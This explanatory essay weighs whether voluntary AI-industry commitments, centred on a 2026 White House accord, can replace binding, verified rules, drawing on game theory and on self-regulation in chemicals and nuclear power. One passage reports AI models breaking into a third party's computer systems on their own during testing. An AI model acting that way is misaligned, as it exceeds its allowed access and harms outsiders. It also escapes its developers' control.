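# Whether voluntary industry guidelines can replace binding verification in governing high-stakes AI development

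## What voluntary guidelines, binding rules and verification are

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have promised governments and the public that they will test those systems for dangers, guard them against theft and withhold them if they prove unsafe. No law required the companies to keep most of these promises when they made them. Whether such promises can replace binding rules is a central question in AI governance, the field concerned with how governments, companies and international bodies should control the technology. The main alternative is law, with outside inspectors to check compliance, and possibly agreements between states, since more than one country is building these systems.

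In autumn 2026 the dispute centered on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. Under the accord, each company is to run internal safety controls and have an outside auditor assess them. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but according to the National Law Review, it creates no legal duty, carries no penalty and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance.

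Critics went after the checking as much as the missing penalty. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, found a gap one level further down. The text has no definition of an independent assessment, so two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigor. (Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells assessments of this kind.)

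### Frontier models and the stakes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing software or helping plan a chemistry experiment. A model at the frontier this year may be unremarkable in two years, so a rule that covers only a fixed list of models soon misses the most capable ones.

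The accord's own list of risks helps explain why people call this work high-stakes: cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems without anyone intending it. The last of these has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI software, on their own during internal testing. According to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), Anthropic, Google and Meta have since disclosed incidents too, and Axios reported in late September that Anthropic and OpenAI alone were investigating tens of thousands. That figure is hard to interpret because an "incident" can presumably be trivial. Some insiders fear much worse than break-ins. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that AI "could kill us all by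 the end of the decade." Even if he is wrong, the Hugging Face case seems awkward for a system of promises, because the victim was a third party and the failure came during testing, before there was a product on sale for a customer or regulator to examine.

With most products, society can wait for harm and then let the courts deal with it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argues roughly this for AI because existing security laws would punish a company for neglect. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* Their reply is strong for help with a biological weapon but not very strong for a stolen password. "High-stakes" is best read as covering the cases where correction afterward comes too late.

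### Promises, rules and checks

A voluntary guideline is a standard of conduct that a company may adopt or drop without breaking a law. One example is the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a named company to follow a stated practice, with no legal penalty attached to the promise itself. The difference is that a guideline can exist without anyone having promised to follow it, while a commitment gives critics a particular company to hold to its word. The White House accord is a set of commitments. A binding rule is a duty under law or treaty that the party cannot drop at will. (Treaties often do allow a state to leave, but with notice and by a set procedure.)

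The line between voluntary and binding is not always clear. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explains "morally binding" as a public commitment backed by political and reputational pressure, which is weaker than law but still has some force. General law can also apply indirectly to voluntary promises. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) points out that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has signaled that it may act against deceptive claims about AI even where no AI-specific law exists. A company that advertised a safeguard it did not have could presumably face such a case, but the offense would be the false advertising, and a company that had promised nothing would not have committed it.

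Verification means that someone other than the party that made a promise gathers evidence on whether that party keeps it. Enforcement is the consequence that follows when someone finds a breach. Either can exist without the other. An inspector can verify compliance without having the power to punish, and a statute can set heavy fines without providing for inspectors, though few breaches would then be proven.

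In arguments about the accord, people often conflate whether a company is allowed to abandon its promise with whether outsiders can tell if the company is keeping it. The two are independent, so there are four combinations.

| | No outsider has the job of checking | Outsiders have the job of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The AI safety pledges that companies gave the Biden administration in 2023 | The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that sends inspectors to its members' plants |
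| Binding | The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty of 1972 without inspections | The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty of 1993 with them |

Voluntary commitments can therefore be checked, and a treaty can bind a state to a duty even if nobody can observe whether the state complies. The accord belongs in the top row because it is voluntary, but whether it belongs in the verified column is not yet settled. The companies have promised to bring in outside auditors, whom they will choose themselves, and the answer depends largely on what those auditors can see.

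BBB National Programs argues for the top right-hand cell, which it calls independent industry self-regulation. It means arrangements like those in advertising and financial reporting, which fall between purely voluntary conduct and formal enforcement by a regulator. The organization runs such programs, so it is hardly neutral, but it usefully distinguishes informing officials from holding companies accountable. It was criticizing a June 2026 executive order that lets developers give the government a short look at a model before release. Such a review helps officials learn about risks, but accountability, it says, usually requires more, including a standard and an independent party to measure the company against it.

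### What it takes to check a promise

Suppose a company promises, "We will secure our model weights." The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines, where the developer can't monitor its use, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Checking the promise takes four steps, and the check fails if any one of them does.

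The first step is to make the promise precise enough that it could turn out to be false. "We will secure our weights" is too vague, because after a theft the company can say it secured them as well as anyone could have. A better version might be "No more than fifty named employees can read the weights, two of them must approve any copy, and a hired team of attackers will fail to extract the file in three months of trying." These numbers are invented, but each part of the claim could turn out to be false.

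US law already sets a similar standard for agreements on foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national security risks, and the law requires its agreements with companies to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a writer whose team negotiated such agreements, applies that test to the accord. It notes that the signers "believe" that each company "should" put controls in place, and that any government lawyer would strike both words because nothing could show them to be false. This is slightly unfair, because the accord closes with a firmer line, "each of our companies are committed to doing this," quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry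 Leaders* (2026). But the firmer wording does not help much, because what the companies promise is vague. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI policy specialist cited in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, noted that the accord does not define "alignment" (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) or "robust internal controls", or propose a way to measure either.

Commitments are easier to check when they have deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, so by New Year's Day each company will have either kept or broken that commitment. They also said that they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by January 31, 2027. This is harder to check, because a company that tries to meet that deadline but misses it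 has still kept its commitment.

Verification also requires access to evidence. To test the claim about weights, a checker needs the record of who opened the file, the list of accounts that can open it, the location of every copy, and permission to attempt a mock theft. Together these would reveal the company's defenses to a thief, so the company has a legitimate reason to refuse. A company with something to hide can give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell the difference.

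The checker must also be competent and independent. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers work, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine internal controls and the evidence for them. Neither group is automatically fit to assess everything. An audit of the weights' security would need both someone able to break into the network and someone able to tell whether the approval records are genuine. On independence, Desai warns about firms that review controls they helped design, and about narrow scope. An auditor might examine the main data center and truthfully report that it is excellent, while a second copy of the weights sits on rented servers that the contract did not mention. Customers would probably read the report as praise for the whole company. National Law Review says an auditor paid by the company can do a meaningful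 review, but only if safeguards protect the auditor's independence, and the accord contains none. Desai's firm would likely gain from stricter entry requirements in this market, but her criteria are conventional ones that auditors in finance and cybersecurity have used for decades.

Last, the report has to reach people who can act on it. Suppose the auditor finds that thirty former employees can still open the file. If only the executive in charge of the next launch is told, the finding may go no further. Under the accord, a board committee receives the auditors' reports, and directors can order the accounts closed or a release delayed. But no one has to publish anything, so the public may have to rely on the company's account of what the auditor found. Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders.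 An agency could take steps that a board might prefer to avoid, if a law gave it the power. Verification ends with the report, and whatever happens to the company afterward is enforcement.

### Three positions

Some people, most prominently Trump, hold that voluntary guidelines suffice. Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that on the day the accord was signed he told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police." He also promised never to "stifle" a technology in which he said the United States leads "by a lot." House Speaker Mike Johnson has likewise called for voluntary commitments, while other members of Congress drafted mandatory safeguards. Supporters of voluntary guidelines disagree about whether outsiders should assess AI systems. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift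 toward stronger safety measures*, reports that Sacks, who advises Trump, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience," but Trump has now endorsed them. It is also possible to approve of the accord without believing that voluntary guidelines suffice. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord's path to self-regulation in many ways a positive step but still sees unanswered questions in how to govern frontier AI.

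Others treat voluntary promises as a stage on the way to law. In this view, companies and auditors learn in practice which controls are useful, and legislators then make those compulsory. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the accord, but about two weeks earlier he had written that the most effective course would be to regulate every frontier developer in the United States, with mandatory transparency and third-party audits. The accord itself includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Trump also signed it, so the first two camps' written positions are closer than their speeches suggest.

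The third position is that only binding, verified rules between states will work. A national law stops at the border, and a government that fears losing a race to a rival has a reason to regulate its own companies lightly. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, comes close to this view. He told the Associated Press that the only way to reduce the risks is "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" that drive unsafe decisions. He did not mention a treaty. But the same day, Trump described AI as a race between the United States and China with no "second place." If he is even roughly right, it is hard to see how either country could change those dynamics alone.

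Much of the evidence for choosing among these positions comes from earlier promises, some about AI and some about chemical plants, reactors or weapons. Four questions make such different cases comparable:

1. What did the party promise?
2. Who could check it?
3. What did a breach cost?
4. What happened?

The third question covers losses of any kind, not only legal penalties, because a company can lose customers or a state can lose allies without a court being involved. The fourth needs some care, since a party may keep a promise simply because it never wanted to do the forbidden thing. A clean record of that kind is weak evidence that the party would keep the promise if it were really tempted to break it.

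## Why a company might keep or break a promise that nobody checks

A company's promise to test its models before release starts to matter when testing would delay a launch by two months and a rival is one month behind. The company then has to weigh what it would gain by skipping the tests against what it would risk. The case against relying on voluntary guidelines rests mostly on the claim that the gains would outweigh the risks.

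### The argument against relying on promises

The argument is that breaking a safety promise gives a company an edge over its competitors. Outsiders can't see the breach, and if they do find out, the damage to the company's reputation is smaller than the edge. Once one company breaks its promise, the others feel pressure to follow, and some competitors operate where no single government's law reaches them. If all of this is true, promises fail when people most need them, and national law only partly solves the problem.

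*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, explains why a company can benefit from being first. The first company can lock in customers and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers, and time spent on safety puts those gains at risk. But the paper concedes that this advantage may be weak. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and knows more about the market and the coming regulation, and some studies of other industries find that latecomers often do better. If the same is true of AI, the first company may have no advantage, and there is less reason to hurry. Companies that replace their models every few months may still race to stay ahead, though, even if there is no point at which one of them wins.

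The claim that outsiders can't see a breach is stronger. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which passengers can't evaluate for themselves. The best reply is that employees can see the breach, and some care enough to resign or talk to a journalist. This check probably works better for flagrant breaches than for subtle ones. An employee might expose a company that ran no tests at all, but it is harder to make a scandal out of a test that took three days when it should have taken three weeks.

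Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that governance below the level of the state is insufficient when the private reward for harmful conduct exceeds "normative sanctions", roughly the disapproval of others. They expect this to be the case with AI. One reason to agree is that the harm may fall on people who never bought the product and so can't punish the company by leaving. But Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, points out that a company that breaks its promises risks public outrage and new laws as well as lost customers, which could hurt it far more than brief bad press. He adds that this pressure only works if governments and the public pay attention, and notes that Google has dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

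When one company cuts its safety spending, its chance of winning the race rises and everyone else's falls, which pressures them to cut too. Askell and colleagues ask why this doesn't happen in every industry, such as pharmaceuticals. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for safety failures, but that doesn't support doing without rules. A better objection is that the pressure depends on how close the race is, since a company two years ahead can let a reckless rival gain a few months without cutting its own safety spending.

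The premise about borders counts against national law at least as much as against promises. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so countries may compete to offer the laxest rules, though they also cite research in which competition between regulators raised standards. On this point the objection favors voluntary commitments, since a pledge can apply in countries that a national statute doesn't cover. Around the time of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, released a safety framework much as its American competitors did.

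### When keeping a promise pays

The first three premises fit into one inequality. Let G be what a company gains by breaking its promise, L what it loses if someone detects the breach, and p the chance of detection. A company that cares only about expected money keeps the promise when

p × L ≥ G.

Suppose that skipping a round of tests is worth $2 billion in earlier sales, and that discovery would cost $5 billion in canceled contracts, lawsuits and new regulation. (Both figures are invented.) The company keeps its promise if the probability of discovery, p, is at least 0.4, since the expected loss then at least equals the gain. If p is only 0.1, the expected loss is $0.5 billion, and the company can expect to gain $1.5 billion by cheating.

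Verification raises p, the chance of detection, and enforcement raises L, the loss if caught, and each can partly make up for the other. If getting caught cost the company $10 billion, a detection chance of 0.2 would be enough to deter it. But if getting caught cost less than $2 billion, no amount of inspection would deter it, because p can't exceed 1. Whether the fines in actual AI laws are large enough is an empirical question.

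L also has a ceiling, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a disaster would do a trillion dollars of damage and the company responsible is worth fifty billion, its calculation leaves out the other 950 billion. Askell and colleagues make this point about catastrophic failures, and it suggests the inequality is least reassuring for the harms that worry people most. But the inequality is too cynical about the people who run and staff these companies, many of whom don't want to hurt anyone. Askell and colleagues treat the purely profit-driven company as a kind of worst case, and warn that assuming companies are like this can help make them so.

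*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies penalties in a simulated population of developers. Acting safely is slower and costs more, but acting unsafely risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's winnings. Before each race, two developers can agree to act safely. If one cheats, the other developer or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. Developers who never made the agreement go unpunished. When punishment burdened the punisher little and slowed the cheater a lot, the arrangement produced safe behavior where safety was best for the group, and left developers free to take risks where the danger was low. When punishment was inefficient, some developers made the promise and cheated.

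Despite its title, this paper is not really evidence for unchecked promises. Joining is voluntary in its model, but breaking a commitment after joining carries a penalty, and the model assumes that cheating gets noticed.

### Two rivals and a late discovery

So far the company has faced a single decision. Real companies meet the same competitors again and again, which gives them another reason to behave, because a rival can retaliate. The standard way to study this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two companies either keep a safety promise or break it, with these invented payoffs (the first number in each cell goes to company A):

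| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its promise | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A breaks its promise | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, A does better by breaking its promise whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B keeps its promise, and 1 instead of 0 if B breaks it. The same is true for B, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by keeping their promises.

Now suppose the game continues indefinitely, and each company keeps its promise until it notices a breach, then breaks its own promise forever. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a company gives to the next round relative to the current one. Keeping the promise forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). If the rival takes k rounds to notice a breach, a cheater collects 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round afterward, which is worth (5 − 4δ^k)/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least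 as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^k, or

δ^k ≥ 0.5.

δ must be at least 0.5 if the rival notices after one round, and at least about 0.84 if it takes four. If each round is a quarter, those delays are three months and a year.

δ is partly a matter of patience, but it also reflects whether the company expects the game to go on. Say a company thinks there is a one-in-five chance each quarter that somebody wins the race outright. Then its δ can't be higher than 0.8. It might still keep its promise if the rival would notice within three quarters (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), but not if noticing takes a year (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). So belief in very fast AI progress undermines cooperation even if nothing else changes. Askell and colleagues similarly note that rapid progress could make AI development more like a game with one round.

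A late discovery also leaves the cheater with a lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster may occur that ends both firms' profits. In one version, a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, some time after building it. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead equal to that delay multiplied by the difference between full speed and the pace of safety research. It keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

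The effect of a detection delay on cooperation depends on how dangerous racing is. At low risk, restraint fails however short the delay is. At high risk, restraint can survive any delay because neither firm wants the disaster. In between, it can survive only if the delay is below a certain limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay with an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with access to its internal systems. But faster detection does not guarantee restraint. In their model, if both firms are racing, neither gains by slowing down alone, whatever the delay.

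### When reassurance may be enough

The prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong model. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he would probably advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that he would prefer this, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange. If both men meant it, they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because in that game a company prefers to race even when it is certain its rival will stop.

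They would instead be in a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but each can catch only a hare alone. Swapping the 5 and the 3 in the table above produces one, because mutual restraint is then worth 5 to each company and racing against a restrained rival is worth 3. If a company thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, restraint is worth 5q on average and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so restraint is better once q exceeds 1/3. A company with that much confidence in its rival would hold back without the threat of a fine, whereas in the one-round prisoner's dilemma it would do better to race however confident it was.

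Askell and colleagues argue more generally that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain a lot from mutual restraint, lose little by being the only one to hold back, gain little by being the only one to cheat, and suffer badly if everybody cheats. The last four conditions are the payoffs in the table. Their suggestions include joint safety research and opening labs to outside scrutiny in small steps, so that neither side risks much at any one step.

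The strategic problem companies face depends partly on how dangerous they think the technology is. *Racing to Ruin* treats this as the difference between a problem of competition and one of coordination. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a numerical example. Two players who always act safely earn an expected 59 points each over the whole race. Two who always act unsafely each earn an expected 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding a final disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better for both only if the probability of that disaster is above about 13 percent. Below that, they are better off both acting unsafely, though their points don't count the effects on anyone else.

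Even when both firms would prefer restraint, slowing down first can be a mistake. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a slight leader that slows down against a rival determined to race earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. The difference is under 2 percent, but enough to make the leader race.

*Racing to Ruin* adds doubt about whether the rival is the kind of firm that would ever stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a middling amount, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both possible. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. The surprise is that faster detection can initially make things worse in the middle case, because it becomes cheap to wait for the rival to stop first. Only when detection is fast enough does immediate stopping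 become stable again. (In this model a firm that stops can never restart, which likely exaggerates the danger of going first.)

An executive's assurance that he would pause if everyone else did is weak evidence of his intentions, because an executive who secretly wanted to race while the others paused would say the same thing. In a stag hunt, where each company prefers to pause as long as the others do, penalties may be unnecessary, but each company still needs some evidence about what the others are doing.

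### Whether more information can make a race worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a well-known model in which information itself is dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some number μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also have a degree of enmity toward each other, and at full enmity a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

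For two teams at full enmity with μ = 2, the formulas give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is one third if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42 percent if each knows both capabilities. In this last case, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team (up to a maximum of 1), so a leader with a close rival takes almost no precautions. Ignorance protects less when there are more teams. With five teams and the same μ, the risk is 60 percent even when nobody knows any team's capability.

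I think this result gives little reason to keep outsiders out of AI companies, because the dangerous information in the model is how capable the rivals are, whereas checking a safety promise requires information about conduct. An evaluator could confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without publishing how well the model performed. The teams also choose their safety level only once, so they can't reward restraint or respond to a breach, which is the main use of detection in a repeated game. The result also has exceptions, since full information can be safer than each team knowing only about itself when enmity and μ are both low.

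Still, information about conduct is hard to separate completely from information about capability. If the promise is to develop slowly, a company needs to know how capable its rival is. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. A sensible compromise may be to publish evidence of conduct widely and share evidence of capability with only a few evaluators.

### The case for voluntary practice as a first stage

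Even so, a legislature shouldn't necessarily start with binding rules. A company can change its testing policy in weeks, while a statute can take years and may be out of date by the time it takes effect. The companies also have much of the relevant expertise. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who can't measure a system's risks may be far too strict or far too lax.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the timing problem as the Collingridge dilemma. Early rules may not match the risks, but if regulators wait, the technology will already be in the hands of people who are harder to control. Voluntary practice is one way to learn in the meantime. Wildeford gives the example of aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations before regulators turned them into formal rules. He sees a similar path for AI, from one company's internal policy to joint commitments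 with governments, then to accepted best practice and finally, if that proves insufficient, to law. As a cautionary example, he cites the National Environmental Policy Act, a well-intentioned US law whose reviews have delayed clean energy projects for years.

Promises can also have legal effects before any AI law exists. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do. If most developers test for a certain danger, a developer that skips the test may find it harder to defend itself, even if it never promised anything. And when the legislature is deadlocked, or the company is in a country whose government has no interest in regulating it, the realistic alternative to a promise may be no rule at all, so even a weak promise seems better.

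I find this case fairly convincing for ordinary products, but it relies on having time to learn from failures and on surviving them. Wildeford himself points out that aviation had decades to learn. He also mentions the 1911 collapse of the Austin Dam, which killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. Learning from disasters like this is terrible, and it only works when the failure is local.

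The other worry is that pledges delay the law they are supposed to prepare the way for. Askell and colleagues observe in a footnote that industries sometimes use self-regulation to preempt government regulation. Much of L, the loss a company fears if it breaks its word, comes from the threat of legislation. If a pledge leads lawmakers to drop a bill, that threat becomes less credible, so L falls and the promise becomes easier to break. The pledge does no such harm if the bill would have failed anyway, but that is usually hard to know. Lawmakers could partly avoid the problem by first passing a fallback law that takes effect automatically if companies miss a stated deadline.

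## Self-regulation in chemical plants, nuclear power and gene research

Chemical manufacturers, nuclear utilities and the biologists who first spliced genes all wrote their own safety rules. The chemical companies at first graded their own compliance and faced no penalty if they fell short. The utilities inspected one another's plants, and a federal agency could close a badly run plant. The biologists began with a voluntary pause. Within two years, rules for anyone who took federal research money replaced it. Together, the three cases offer a rough test of the popular idea that self-regulation works when a regulator backs it.

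### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990, and that most people outside a plant's immediate neighborhood didn't distinguish one company from another. A careful company's reputation therefore suffered when others were careless, and it could do little about this alone. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade group now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. The association had about 180 members, which made most of the industry's output.

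The code listed more than a hundred management practices in areas such as emergency planning, worker safety and pollution. It specified procedures but set no pollution limits. Members had to pursue an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases," which, as King and Lenox point out, a company could do by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. The pressure on laggards came from meetings where they had to face their peers.

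Outsiders could make only crude checks. Members were supposed to make their safety and environmental policies public, so in 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy organization, called 192 member plants and asked nine questions about these policies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that 58 percent responded and that 17 percent of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the plants called. The association then introduced reviews by industry peers. When the advocacy group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

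Emissions are a better test of how clean a plant is than how its staff treat callers. Since 1987, larger American plants have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). King and Lenox used ten years of these reports, from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms. Responsible Care included 130 of the firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the rest served as the comparison group. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit in a given year, and scored each firm by how far its plants were above or below that.

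Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and improved more slowly. The yearly gap in improvement was small, about 0.045 of the standard deviation among comparable plants. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of emission cuts was about 11 percentage points higher than before the code, while members' rate rose by less than 2 points.

When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test has little data to draw on, because it relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look worse. It is safer to conclude that members did no better than other firms than that the code made them worse. Even this would have been hard to see without a comparison group, because the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly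 half over the period and the association could have claimed credit. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

Firms that join a program differ from firms that don't, and that can distort the comparison. If a firm joins because its plants are unusually hard to clean up, the code will look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by finding something that pushes a firm to join but doesn't directly affect the plant under study. One answer was the firm's other plants. Suppose that local politics in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining then costs Dow less, which makes its plant in Louisiana more likely to be in the program, although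 New Jersey politics has no direct effect on pollution in Louisiana. (The method fails if Dow carries what it learned in New Jersey over to Louisiana.)

In a sample of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to equivalent plants outside the program. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so the difference amounts to roughly four years of progress. This figure is uncertain, however. An earlier version of the study with fewer plants, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that the main effect on pollution per employee was between a 2 percent reduction and a 12 percent increase. Whether the program did harm seems to depend on the sample and the method, but neither version found that it reduced pollution on average.

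The same two economists got the opposite result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. A simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

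The same code failed on pollution but worked on accidents, likely because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while fumes drift over other people's homes. In the condition p × L ≥ G, a company has little to gain (G) by neglecting explosions, so it may keep that promise even if nobody checks. AI pledges probably divide in a similar way. A developer that lets thieves copy its model weights loses its own most valuable asset, so it has a selfish reason to guard them. If it skips a test for whether the model helps with biological weapons, most of the possible victims are strangers, so a pledge to run that test needs outside checking more than a pledge to protect the weights.

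### What outside certification added

By 2002, the association recognized that government regulation had caught up with much of its code and that companies were beginning to distance themselves from the program. That year it approved a requirement that, from 2005, every member have an independent auditor certify its management practices. The first certifications were due by the end of 2007, with renewal every three years. Critics had asked for this reform, and it gave researchers a second experiment with the same industry and code.

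*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after certification became mandatory with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, to cancel out anything that affected the whole industry, such as a new law. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect either.

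A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a modest benefit, especially with accidents, which are rare. There may also have been fewer accidents left to prevent. Li and colleagues (2014) found that from 1995 to 2010 members no longer had significantly fewer accidents than the rest of the industry, either because the code's early benefit had worn off or because other companies had caught up. They suggest that companies were already following the safety rules out of self-interest, so an auditor had little to add.

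That explanation doesn't work for pollution, where members had plenty of room to improve. A better one may be that the auditors only checked whether a company had a system for managing its environmental performance. A plant can have an excellent system, with targets and regular reviews, and still emit more than its neighbor. The same objection applies to promises to have an outsider assess an AI company's "internal controls". An auditor could confirm that a developer has a procedure for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release without finding out whether the model is too dangerous.

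In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King says that effective programs discipline their members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and that they also seem to need clear, impartial evaluation of compliance. Certification provided something like that evaluation but left the way members were disciplined largely unchanged.

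### Nuclear inspectors and the agency behind them

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later that year on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The institute is private, and the utilities that own the plants pay for it. By around 2010 it was inspecting 104 reactors, run by 26 utilities, every two years, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports. Some inspectors work at other plants, so they know where to look, and they bring good ideas back to their own plants.

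The institute grades each plant and shows the grades to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of people whose opinion he probably values. A bad grade also costs money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Responsible Care, whose members graded themselves, largely lacked both kinds of pressure.

The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the utilities' belief that a serious accident at any one plant could turn the public against all of them. Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents but, as King and Lenox note, he also thought it had advantages that the chemical industry lacked. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and regulation left them with less reason to compete. It also had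 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet." The institute could refer a stubborn member to the NRC, though by King and Lenox's count it had shared its own assessment of a plant only twice.

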